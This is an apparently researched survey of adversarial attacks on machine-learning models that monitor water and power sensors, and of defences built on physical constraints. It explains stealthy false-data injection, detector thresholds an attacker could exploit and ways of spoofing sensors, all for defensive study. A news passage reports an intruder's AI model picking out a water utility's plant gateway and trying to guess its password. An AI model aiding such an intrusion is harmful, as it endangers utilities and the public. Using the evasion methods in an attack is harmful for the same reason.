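# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning models that read infrastructure sensors, and defences that use physical constraints

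## What learned models do with infrastructure sensors, and how they can be misled

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately changes its inputs. In infrastructure, these inputs are sensor readings, such as tank levels and flows in a water plant, voltages in a power grid, pressures along a pipeline, and strains in a bridge. In a typical plant, each sensor reports to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps and valves. The PLCs report to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, where operators watch the process and a learned model usually gets its data. Someone who can write to any of these links can change what the model receives without physically tampering with the plant.

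Physical laws limit the values the readings can take, however. Water that enters a tank and does not leave it raises the level, and the currents flowing into a junction of a grid equal the currents flowing out. An attacker who falsifies readings carelessly breaks relations like these, so a defender can check for violations. Researchers who study physical defences try to determine whether a careful attacker can avoid breaking them, and how much doing so hinders the attack.

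### Three kinds of model

A classifier puts a label on a set of readings. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one to sort alarms in a simulated water network by cause: a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, an unusual but legitimate change in operation, or a faulty sensor. It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, trained on 200 labelled six-hour windows, 50 for each cause. On new windows with the same sorts of event, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 to 0.93. (F1 combines the share of real events a model finds with the share of its labels that are right; macro-F1 averages this over the classes, and 1 is perfect.) When they retrained it with one sort of event left out and tested it on that sort, the score fell to about 0.24, roughly chance. This dependence on labelled examples is a problem because a utility has few confirmed cyberattacks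 to train on and none of a new kind.

An anomaly detector avoids the problem by learning only from normal operation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven such detectors on data from SWaT, a small research water plant in Singapore. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the 44 sensor and actuator values from one moment into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. Because it has trained only on normal values, it tends to reconstruct normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so the difference between the readings and their reconstruction, called the residual, serves as the alarm score. Another detector does the same for 30 consecutive records, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences. Others forecast the next reading and use the forecast error as the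 score. All of them need a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Ozbek and colleagues used labelled attacks to help set theirs, but utilities mostly lack such data. The alternative is to set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores on normal data.

A learned state estimator outputs numbers rather than a classification. In a power grid, the "state" is the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus (node), which operators reconstruct from noisy and incomplete meter readings. Conventional software fits the power-flow equations to the readings, and a bad-data detector rejects readings that leave too large a residual. A learned estimator maps readings to the state directly. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a deep autoencoder that uses physical equations as a guide and meets the real-time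 demands of large grids. A wrong voltage within the usual range looks the same as a correct one, and the error passes to other grid software that takes the estimated state as input.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a learned model gives the wrong output. Let $x$ be the true readings, $r$ the change (the perturbation), $f$ the model, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Zhang and colleagues give two ways to search for the change. The attacker can look for the smallest one that alters the output,

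$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x),$$

or for the most damaging one within a size limit $\delta$,

$$\max_r L(f(x+r), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \leq \delta.$$

The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size, and the choice of norm affects which attacks count as small. Take 43 readings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One attacker adds 0.1 to all of them, and another adds 0.6 to a single one. The $\ell_0$ norm counts changed readings, so it gives 43 for the first attack and 1 for the second. The $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest single change, so it gives 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The $\ell_2$ norm, ordinary straight-line distance, makes them almost equal (0.66 and 0.6). A limit in $\ell_\infty$ therefore represents an attacker who can reach every sensor but must keep each change small, while a limit in $\ell_0$ represents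 one who controls a few sensors and can make them report any value.

An attacker usually finds a good perturbation by following the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each reading. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker does not know them, but can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, or estimate the gradient by querying the real model. Zhang and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic and the white-box case more useful to a defender, because it shows the worst case.

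An attack differs from a sensor fault in where the error comes from. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, write a falsified reading at time $k$ as $\bar{y}_k = y_k + \delta_k$, the true reading plus a bias. The same formula would fit a drifting instrument, but drift does not depend on the model's weak spots or on the neighbouring sensors, and it normally affects one instrument. An attacker chooses the sensors, the moment and the size of the bias, and can adjust several readings so that they agree with one another (in power grids this is called false data injection). A model that copes with noise and drift may therefore still fail against an attacker.

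*The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack from BATADAL, a public set of simulated attacks on a water network. An intruder sends the controller of two pumps a false tank level of 0.5 metres. One pump starts when the level is below 4 metres and the other when it is below 1 metre, so both run for the whole 60 hours of the attack, and the tank fills to its full 6.5 metres and overflows. To hide the rise from the operators, the intruder also adds a time-varying offset to the level that SCADA receives. Nobody computed that offset against a particular learned model, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. Much of the published evidence on detectors concerns attacks of this broader kind.

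### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the loss small under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|r\| \leq \delta} L(f_\theta(x+r), y) \right].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above, which is to find the most harmful allowed perturbation for each training example. The outer part adjusts the parameters to do well on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over those perturbed examples. In practice, the two alternate. A few gradient steps find a harmful perturbation, one training step corrects for it, and the search starts again against the corrected model. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it protects only against perturbations within the norm limit that the inner search is good enough to find.

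Mustafa and colleagues tried a simpler version of this on SWaT. They generated 112,480 adversarial samples in a single round against one neural network, using a method from image recognition that changes the most influential inputs first. They then trained three tree-based classifiers on these samples together with normal records. The main reported result is 95% accuracy on the SWaT attack recording, but 88% of that recording is normal operation, and one of the three classifiers scored 88% by labelling every record normal. The best one still missed 19,840 of 53,900 attack records, about 37%. Even this result probably overstates performance, because the training samples were altered copies of records from the test recording. The test also used the original attacks, so it gives little evidence of how the classifiers would perform against new adversarial examples.

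### Why results from images do not carry over

Most attack and defence methods come from image recognition, where an attacker can spread a tiny change across many inputs of the same kind, such as the two million pixels in a 2,000 by 1,000 image. The BATADAL network reports only 43 variables, each with its own meaning and a normal range that shifts with the season and operating conditions.

The readings are also coupled. Unlike a changed pixel in an image, a changed power flow disagrees with the flows next to it. The standard for image attacks, that a person should not notice the change, therefore makes little sense here. A small change that upsets a balance can raise an alarm, while a large one may pass if it is consistent with the other readings. The combinations that pass make up the feasible set. Zhang and colleagues report a study in which power balance, operating limits and bad-data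 detection together made a learned model of grid security harder to attack. Adding a constraint does not always help, however. In another study they review, the power balance affected how far an attacker could safely be allowed to perturb the inputs at some operating points, but had no effect once the limits on generation and load were in place.

A tank level cannot jump, so a false one also has to change plausibly from sample to sample, and the BATADAL test attacks last from one to several days. Finally, someone attacking an image usually has access to all of it, whereas meters are spread across many places and use different links. Having few sensors can also help the attacker. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators and one controller for each of its six stages, so an intruder in a single controller already controls a fair share of the readings. According to Zhang and colleagues, most studies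 of learned models in power grids ignore limits on access and assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the system and the model's inputs.

### Learned correlations and physical laws

The levels of two tanks in a town may move together because both drain at breakfast time, but a public holiday or a burst main can break that pattern. A physical constraint is a relation that the process itself enforces, such as inflow equalling outflow plus the change in storage. Readings that violate it must contain an error or leave out a flow. A detector trained on normal data learns both kinds of relation and cannot tell them apart.

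Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, compared six detectors trained on normal BATADAL data with a set of checks that a language model had written and tested on the same data. The checks include tank balances, the pressure rise a pump should give at a certain flow, and whether two pressures on a shared main agree. The best of the six detectors flagged 35% of the attacked hours in the test set, while the checks flagged 87%. Four of the seven test attacks include concealment. On those, no learned detector kept its alarm on for more than 36% of any attack, while the checks kept theirs on for 82% to 99%. A convincing explanation is that daily demand and pump switching account for most of the variation in a water network, so a replayed tank level is a small deviation compared with that variation, but a very large one when measured against a relation that hardly varies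 in normal operation.

Several limitations weaken the result somewhat. A simulator produced the data, so the physical laws hold in it by construction, and the BATADAL attackers did not know about these checks. F1 fell by 0.28 when the language model wrote its checks from the plant description alone, so knowing the laws was not enough. One test attack falsified a tank level on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed in its normal band, and the checks missed it for four fifths of its duration. Some of the checks also encode switching rules, such as which tank level starts a pump. Software enforces these rules, so an intruder who reprograms the controller can change them.

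### The data behind most studies

Long recordings of real utilities under attack are not publicly available, so researchers work with small testbeds and simulations. Goh, Adepu and colleagues recorded data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), for *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017). SUTD also runs a water-distribution testbed, WADI, and describes it in *Water Distribution (WaDi)*. For power grids, researchers usually start with the IEEE test cases, such as the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999).

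| Data | What it is | Readings | Attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Scaled-down treatment plant, six stages, about 19 litres a minute | 51 sensors and actuators, every second for 11 days | 36, over four days | Goh and colleagues |
| WADI | Scaled-down city distribution network | 123 sensors and actuators over 16 days | 15, over two days | SUTD |
| BATADAL | Simulated town network with 388 junctions, 7 tanks and 11 pumps | 43 variables, hourly, about 21 months in three sets | 14 | Taormina and colleagues |
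| IEEE 14-bus case | Description of part of a US Midwest grid in 1962 | None; each study computes its own | None | University of Washington |

SWaT's great strength is that it has real water, pumps and sensor noise. However, *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes it as the size of a room, and it has no customers. The treated water went to waste during the recording. The operators started with empty tanks, so the first five or six hours of "normal" data show the plant filling up. Of the 36 attacks, 26 affect a single point, which makes them a poor test of defences against coordinated falsification. The number of attacks is also unsettled, as SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41 for the same four days. The university has since added recordings, most recently in February and March 2026, according to SUTD's *Summary of available datasets*.

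WADI distributes part of the water that SWaT treats, so it resembles a town's water network more than a treatment plant. The testbed was unstable for parts of the original run, and in 2019 SUTD published a version of the dataset without the affected readings, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Unlike the testbeds, BATADAL offers a full year of normal operation on a network modelled on a real one. All its data come from a hydraulic simulator with fairly regular demand, and *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) points out that it has no real measurements or water-quality data. This favours any defence built on hydraulic equations, because the data and the defence share the same physics. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the same advantage in their own simulated benchmark and note that field data would add modelling error. Even in BATADAL, the water balance does not close exactly, because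 the simulator advances in 15-minute steps while the data give one reading an hour, so an hourly flow can miss what happened in between.

The IEEE cases are the furthest from real grid operation. They describe only a network, so a researcher has to choose loads, solve the power-flow equations, add noise and invent the attacks. The 14-bus case has no line limits. The larger 118-bus case, from the same grid in the same year, has them, but ICSEG's *IEEE 118-Bus System*, a page from a research centre at the University of Illinois, quotes a warning that they "are made up", so a defence that rejects readings above them is enforcing invented limits. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) adds that such cases commonly leave out real equipment, such as inverter controls and transformer tap changers, and advises caution with methods tested on them. Better models of the US grid exist,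 but they are confidential. In *EPIGRIDS*, Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues (2026) document open synthetic grids of up to 78,484 buses as a partial remedy. They note that training data for finding the cheapest safe dispatch of power plants, a major grid task, still come mostly from perturbing a handful of base cases, and that nobody knows whether a model trained this way works on a grid built by a different method.

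## Stating what an attacker can change

To judge a defence, we need to know which attacker it should stop. A threat model describes that attacker, ideally before testing begins. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in their position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this description should cover the whole system, not only the learned model. Attackers usually want more than a wrong output, and they have to get past every layer of the system, including those that use no machine learning. In a plant, these include fixed limits on readings, the conventional bad-data detector and the operator.

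### What to write down

The table lists the items a threat model needs, with an invented example for an anomaly detector at a small water utility.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The wrong output the attacker wants, and the harm that follows | No alarm while a tank overflows |
| Access budget | Which readings the attacker can change | All nine readings from one pumping station, none from the other three sites |
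| Knowledge of the process | Layout, equations, daily routine | A full network map and a year of past readings |
| Knowledge of the model | Structure, parameters, alarm threshold | The type of model but not its parameters |
| Time per sample | How long the attacker has to compute each false reading | 15 minutes |
| Stealth | Which checks and people must notice nothing, and for how long | The detector, the tank-level limits and the operator on duty, for six hours |

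The attacker's goal largely determines whether physical constraints can help. To hide an event, the attacker has to keep the alarm score low for as long as the event lasts, using readings that agree with one another. One implausible reading is enough to cause a false alarm, and a consistency check only adds another alarm the attacker can set off. A utility that mainly worries about false alarms, perhaps because its operators would start to ignore the detector, gains little from adding such checks. With learned state estimators, an attacker can also aim to steer decisions, because a false flow or voltage can make the operator's software choose a wasteful or unsafe setting.

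The access budget is most useful when it lists the specific readings an attacker can change. "Five sensors" could mean five tank levels in different parts of town or every meter around one pump. The second set is more useful to an attacker, because comparing those readings could reveal a false one, but the attacker can change them all together.

Knowledge of the process and knowledge of the model should be listed separately, because an intruder can learn the process from drawings and old data without ever seeing the detector's software. On stealth, Zhang and colleagues point out that a false input to a power-grid model must not only fool the model but also get past the operator and the detectors already in place.

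### Routes to a false reading

The route an attacker takes largely determines the access budget. An attacker on the network link to one controller can access only that controller's readings. Getting in sometimes takes no skill. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026), a quarterly review by the security company's industrial team, describes breaches of the gauges that monitor fuel tanks at US petrol stations. Anyone could reach the gauges online without a password, and the intruders made them display false fuel levels. Officials said no physical damage followed.

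A gateway collects data from the plant and passes it to other computers. An intruder there can alter everything a model receives, even while the controllers still get true readings and the plant runs normally. An intruder in the archive, a database of past readings, can do much the same if the model reads from it. Changing older records can also corrupt the next round of training, an attack known as data poisoning.

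Finally, an attacker can interfere with the sensor itself, so that it measures the wrong value. Encrypting or authenticating the network traffic does not help, because the reading is already wrong when the sensor sends it.

The best-documented examples of this last route concern solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. In *Hall Spoofing*, Barua and Al Faruque (2020) used an external magnetic field to disturb an inverter's Hall sensor, which measures a current by the magnetic field that the current creates. On a scaled-down grid with a commercial 140-watt inverter, they changed the output voltage by 31.52% and increased the real power 3.44 times. They simulated the effect on a larger, 2.3-megawatt grid and discussed a 100-kilowatt inverter, but physically tested neither.

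Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *ReThink*, reported that the earlier magnetic attack required a device within 10 centimetres of the inverter. Using electromagnetic interference instead, they affected both voltage and current sensors from 100 to 150 centimetres away. In tests on five commercial kilowatt-size inverters and a working rural microgrid, they shut inverters down, reduced their output or damaged them permanently. Their attacker must also know the inverter beforehand, which in practice means buying the same model and experimenting on it. The inverters were vulnerable partly because their control algorithms assumed that the sensors were reliable and did not check their measurements for consistency, a weakness directly relevant to defences that use physical constraints.

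Al Faruque told pv magazine in March 2026 that he was "not aware of any reported cases so far", though he thinks most such incidents would go unreported. Both studies also targeted an inverter's own controller, and neither tested a learned model that reads many sites. To coordinate false readings across several sites, an attacker would need a device at each one. For most threat models, interference with sensors therefore justifies a small access budget, limited to equipment a stranger can approach.

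### Why consistent falsification leaves no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that an attacker who can change several readings and knows the equations that connect them can defeat the standard check in power grids. They set out the result at length in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

Let a grid have $m$ meters and $n$ unknown state variables, with $m \geq n$. The simplified "DC" model of power flow treats the grid as linear, so the readings are

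$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $x$ is the state (mainly voltage angles), $e$ is measurement noise, and the matrix $H$ contains the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z,$$

where $W$ gives noisier meters less weight. The bad-data detector then raises an alarm if the norm of the residual $z - H\hat{x}$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$.

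Now the attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{x}_a = \hat{x} + (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W a.$$

If the attacker chooses $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$, the last term reduces to $c$, so $\hat{x}_a = \hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

exactly what it was before. The estimate has moved by $c$, which can be as large as the attacker likes, and the alarm depends on a number that has not changed.

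For example, suppose two pipes merge into a third, each pipe has a flow meter, and the meters read 30, 20 and 50 litres a second. The state consists of the two inflows, so $m = 3$ and $n = 2$. If an attacker adds 5 to the first meter alone, the measured inflows sum to 55 while the outflow meter reads 50. With equal weights, least squares spreads this mismatch over the three meters and leaves a residual of size $5/\sqrt{3}$, or about 2.9. If the attacker also adds 5 to the third meter, the readings become 35, 20 and 55, and the residual is zero.

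The readings $z + Hc$ are what the meters would give, with the same noise, if the true state were $x + c$, so a perfectly accurate estimator should return $x + c$. Adversarial training cannot fix this in a learned model, because $x + c$ is the right estimate for the readings it receives. Only further information can expose the attack, such as a meter the attacker cannot tamper with or a history that makes the new state implausible.

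Liu and colleagues proved that a stealthy injection always exists if the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters, whichever ones they are. In the example, any two meters are enough. In the IEEE 300-bus case, which has 1,122 meters, this guarantee requires more than 800. However, each meter in a grid depends on only a few state variables, so a well-chosen set can be much smaller. In their simulations, an attacker who could pick the meters usually needed only 10 to shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount.

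The same algebra shows that a defender can rule out every injection of this kind only if the protected meters determine the whole state by themselves. That takes at least $n$ protected meters, or about 300 in the 300-bus case. Protecting fewer meters still limits which state variables the attacker can change.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs the current matrix $H$, which changes with maintenance and outages and which normally only the control centre has. Many meters are in guarded substations, and an experienced operator may notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids. In a nonlinear model $z = h(x) + e$, the corresponding injection is $h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$, which depends on the current state, so the attacker has to know or estimate the state as well as the equations. However, real checks tolerate some residual,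 and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this tolerance to inject errors even when an exact $a = Hc$ is impossible.

### Four attackers on a water network

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, asked how much an attacker on a water network gains from each kind of knowledge. A water network obeys a mass balance, which conserves water at each junction, and an energy balance, in which the pressure loss along each pipe matches the flow. The operator in their simulations checks these balances, estimates the state by weighted least squares and runs a statistical detector on the residuals. Albustami and Taha defined four attacks that differ in which of these checks the attacker tries to satisfy.

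| Attack | Satisfies the balances | Evades the detector | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stealth | Yes | Yes | Local layout and hydraulic parameters, detector settings, estimator configuration |
| Hydraulics-aware | Yes | Not attempted | Local layout and hydraulic parameters |
| Hydraulics-unaware | Not attempted | Yes | Detector settings, estimator configuration |
| Random | Not attempted | Not attempted | Normal operating range of the sensors |

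The attacker's goal was to raise the cost of pumping. On Net1, a small benchmark network, the full-stealth attacker could change up to three readings around one pump, each by at most 10%. For the first four hours the attacker found no falsification that raised the cost, probably because the pump was off and any sudden change would have set off the detector. After that, costs rose by 7 to 15%, and neither the balances nor the detector revealed the attack.

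An attacker who ignored the detector gained only slightly more than a fully stealthy one. Ignoring the hydraulics gained more, but it left mass-balance errors of up to 400 gallons a minute (about 1,500 litres), which a basic check would flag at once. The hydraulics-aware attack kept these errors below $10^{-7}$ gallons a minute. Random changes did the most damage and were the easiest to detect. In this case, the physical balances restricted the attacker more than the statistical detector did. However, the result comes from one small network and one detector setting. A stricter detector would have restricted the attacker more, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

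Albustami and Taha also compared two detectors. The chi-squared detector combines all residuals at one moment into a single number and compares it with a threshold. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector follows each sensor separately over time. For a residual $r_k$ at step $k$, it computes

$$c_k = \max(0,\; c_{k-1} + |r_k| - b)$$

and raises an alarm when $c_k$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $b$ is slightly above the normal average residual, so ordinary noise does not build up but a persistent deviation does. The chi-squared detector let the attacker falsify the pump flow by more, because adding up many residuals can hide a large one. CUSUM is no cure, however. A residual that stays at or just below $b$ never adds to the sum, so an attacker who knows $b$ can maintain a small bias indefinitely.

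An attacker would usually have enough time to compute the false readings. Each set took 0.5 to 2 seconds, while water utilities usually work in steps of 15 to 60 minutes. On a testbed like SWaT, which records every second, the same computation would sometimes finish too late. A large network does not prevent the attack either, because the attacker needs to know only the part around the targeted sensors. In both their networks, Albustami and Taha found several places where an attacker could produce consistent false data by changing two or three readings. They recommend measuring connected quantities with independent sensors, especially around pumps and tanks.

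On the larger Net3 network, changes of 5% raised the day's costs by 62.74%, but this figure needs caution because the simulation's pump-scheduling software could choose speeds near zero, which real utilities normally forbid. The simulated attacker also used the same hydraulic model as the operator, which is why the balance errors were so small. A real attacker would have the wrong roughness for some pipes and leave larger errors. But the operator's model would also be imperfect, so the operator would need a wider tolerance to avoid false alarms. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger. None of the simulations included a learned model.

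### What real attackers do

All of these attackers solve optimisation problems, but there is little evidence that real attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then examined web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the ones they studied more closely used decades-old tricks. In an anti-phishing contest, two of the top three teams relied entirely on their expertise in the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe attackers by the resources an attack requires, including human effort.

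*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. When the researchers presented it, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their cases also come from phishing and spam, where attackers make many low-effort attempts. Sabotage of a water plant is rarer and attracts better-funded groups, and few utilities run learned detectors that anyone would need to evade. The lack of incidents is therefore weaker evidence that attackers don't compute gradients for infrastructure than it is for email.

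Researchers in neighbouring fields disagree about how much a lack of gradients limits an attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors, argues that real attackers lack access to gradients and that simple blind changes are the practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. That search requires feedback on each attempt, which an intruder in a plant may not get, though a substitute model could supply it. An injection of the form $a = Hc$ requires knowledge of the process but no gradients.

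That knowledge does seem to be scarce. Kaspersky's researchers described many modern attempts on industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a Help Net Security article on the company's review of attacks in the second quarter of 2026. The article itself concludes that engineering knowledge is what is scarce, and it contrasts two cases from the review. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had not finished the part that would have changed the treatment process.

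Evgeny Goncharov, who heads the same Kaspersky team, sounds less reassuring. In Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector*, he says attackers are realising that targeting industrial equipment "is not rocket science". The two views are compatible, since stopping a factory takes much less understanding than falsifying its readings for hours without anyone noticing. Crude falsification does happen, as it did with the fuel gauges. Help Net Security also reports that, since at least March 2026, a group US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been changing the data on operators' screens at American facilities, including water systems.

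AI tools are starting to supply some of the missing knowledge. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and was using Anthropic's Claude to explore the office network. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the plant's systems, rated it a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the plant. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by August US officials were warning of an AI-generated script aimed at a device common in critical infrastructure. Attacks on US water systems had changed water pressure in some towns and led to precautionary boil-water notices. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and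 expertise needed to understand specialised equipment.

Nobody in these reports used AI to compute a stealthy falsification, and Dragos saw no new industrial capability. That is weak reassurance, because the equations are in textbooks, and newer models are more capable than those the Monterrey intruder had and are good at writing optimisation programs. Local facts, such as pipe sizes and alarm settings, are harder to get, but Albustami and Taha expect an intruder to infer much of this from SCADA settings and past readings.

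### Choosing the attacker to defend against

A utility can find out which readings share a controller, a gateway or a password, and can separate them, but it has no way to know what an intruder knows. It is therefore safer to base the access budget on how the system is connected and to assume that the attacker knows the process equations and the type of model.

Testing against one strong attacker is not enough. Crude attackers are more common, and a defence built against small, optimised changes may miss a large, clumsy one. A reasonable minimum is to test three attackers with the same access. The first knows nothing and replays old readings or adds an offset. The second knows the process but not the model. The third is adaptive and knows the process, the model and the defence. If a detector stops the first two but not the third, its protection depends on keeping the model and the defence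 secret. Such a detector can still be worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences of this kind are valuable because attackers with limited knowledge are more common.

The tests are also worth repeating with a larger access budget, from one controller to several and then to the gateway. If every reading reaches the model through one gateway, an intruder there controls all $m$ meters, and in the linear case a stealthy falsification always exists. Sending a few key readings by a separate route would then help more than any improvement to the model.

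## Writing down the physical constraints and checking that they hold

A threat model specifies which readings an attacker can change. The physical constraints determine which of those changes would still look like a working plant, so a designer has to write them down and test them on recordings of normal operation. Leaving out a constraint makes the attacker appear to have more freedom than the plant allows. If a listed constraint does not hold, the defence rejects genuine readings, and any test that relies on the constraint misses attacks that would work.

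### Kinds of constraint

A constraint can be an equality or an inequality. It can be static, linking readings from the same moment, or dynamic, linking readings from different moments. Some constraints apply only while an actuator, such as a pump, valve or circuit breaker, is in a certain state. The water examples below include relations that *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) give for SWaT data. The power examples are textbook relations.

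| Kind | Water | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Static equality | The flow into SWaT's reverse-osmosis unit equals the sum of three other metered flows | The currents into a busbar equal the currents out of it |
| Dynamic equality | The change in a tank's level, times its area, equals inflow minus outflow | The change in a battery's stored energy equals energy in minus energy out and losses |
| Static inequality | A tank's level lies between empty and full | The real power entering a line is at least the power leaving it |
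| Dynamic inequality | A level cannot rise faster than the inlet can fill the tank | A steam generator can change its output only so fast |
| Actuator condition | A stopped pump passes no water | An open breaker carries no current |

Equalities usually restrict an attacker more than inequalities do. At a junction of three pipes, any two flows determine the third, so the feasible set shrinks from a volume to a plane. An inequality only rules out readings beyond a limit, so it doesn't restrict an attacker who stays well within it. The table omits line ratings and permitted voltage ranges because a grid can exceed them. A reading above a rating may be a real overload, which a defence should not discard.

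A dynamic equality can expose a falsification even when each reading looks normal on its own. In one SWaT attack, the intruder lowered a reported tank level by 1 millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. Nijsse and colleagues' tank balance, which compares readings 5 seconds apart, flagged the attack. Slower attacks are harder to catch because they can stay within the tolerance at each step while the errors add up. If the tolerance were 1 millimetre per 5-second step, an attacker could shift the reported level by 72 centimetres in an hour undetected. Checking the balance over longer periods as well limits how far the attacker can shift it.

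Actuator conditions need the most care. Flow takes time to start and stop, so Nijsse and colleagues ignore records made while a pump or valve is switching. Rules set by the control program are also easy to mistake for physical constraints. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that a pump must be running when its own tank is high, the next tank is low and the valve between them is open. This rule comes from the control program, since the pump could stay off without violating any physical law.

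A constraint is useful only if the plant has the meters to check it. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, simulated a process with six flows and four flow balances. With meters on all six flows, all four balances can be checked. With meters on only three of them, the only relation left to check is that the first flow equals the fifth. The remaining metered flow appears in no relation, so an attacker could report any value for it.

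### Engineering equations

The most trustworthy constraints come from the plant's drawings and basic physics, but writing them takes a lot of work. Feng and colleagues add that a plant as built never perfectly matches its design, and that people rarely find relations that span several subsystems. The drawings also leave out many numbers, such as the true flow of a worn pump.

Nijsse and colleagues therefore took the form of each relation from physics and its coefficients from data. They were designing a check in which utilities that train a shared detector each prove that their training data obey the constraints. For every tank, they regressed the change in level on the plant's flow meters and kept the equation if it explained at least 60% of the variation. They kept an actuator rule if the pump or valve's state split the flow into clearly separate groups. They then set each tolerance from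 the residuals on a separate stretch of normal data.

This produced five relations on SWaT, or nine with looser criteria. The five detected 12 of the 35 attacks that Nijsse and colleagues counted in the recording, and the nine detected 20, so much of the plant remained uncovered. On WADI, they found seven actuator rules but no tank balance. On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, they found three weak balances and no actuator rules. They conclude that their method suits only hydraulic and mass-conserving processes. Constraints for a boiler could come from other physical laws, but someone would have to write them down.

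A physical form lets an engineer check the fitted coefficients. In a tank with a base of 2 square metres, an inflow of 1 cubic metre an hour raises the level by about 0.7 millimetres in 5 seconds. A fitted value far from this suggests a faulty meter or a missing flow, even if the equation fits the recording well.

### Rules learned from data

The alternative is to let an algorithm search for relations. Feng and colleagues look for rules of the form "whenever X is true, Y is true" that hold without exception in a log of normal operation. On two water testbeds, they found far more rules than the engineers had written, and the learned rules detected anomalies better.

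Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used an older method with the same logic, due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each rule that any observation contradicts. Let $x_1$ mean "the pump is on" and $x_2$ mean "water is flowing". There are four possible rules:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2), \quad (x_1 \lor \neg x_2), \quad (\neg x_1 \lor x_2), \quad (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2).$$

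A record with the pump off and no flow contradicts the first rule, and a record with the pump on and water flowing contradicts the fourth. That leaves the second and third rules, which together mean that water flows exactly when the pump is on.

Suppose a standby pump now takes over, so that water flows with the first pump off. This record eliminates the second rule, which was not a physical law and had survived only because the log contained no counterexample. A rule that Nijsse and colleagues mined from SWaT, which ties a flow to a pump called P-101, probably survived for a similar reason. In attack 34, the intruder switched P-101 off, the standby pump kept the water flowing, and the rule flagged the attack. The flow broke no law of physics, and the same rule would raise a false alarm whenever operators took P-101 out for repair.

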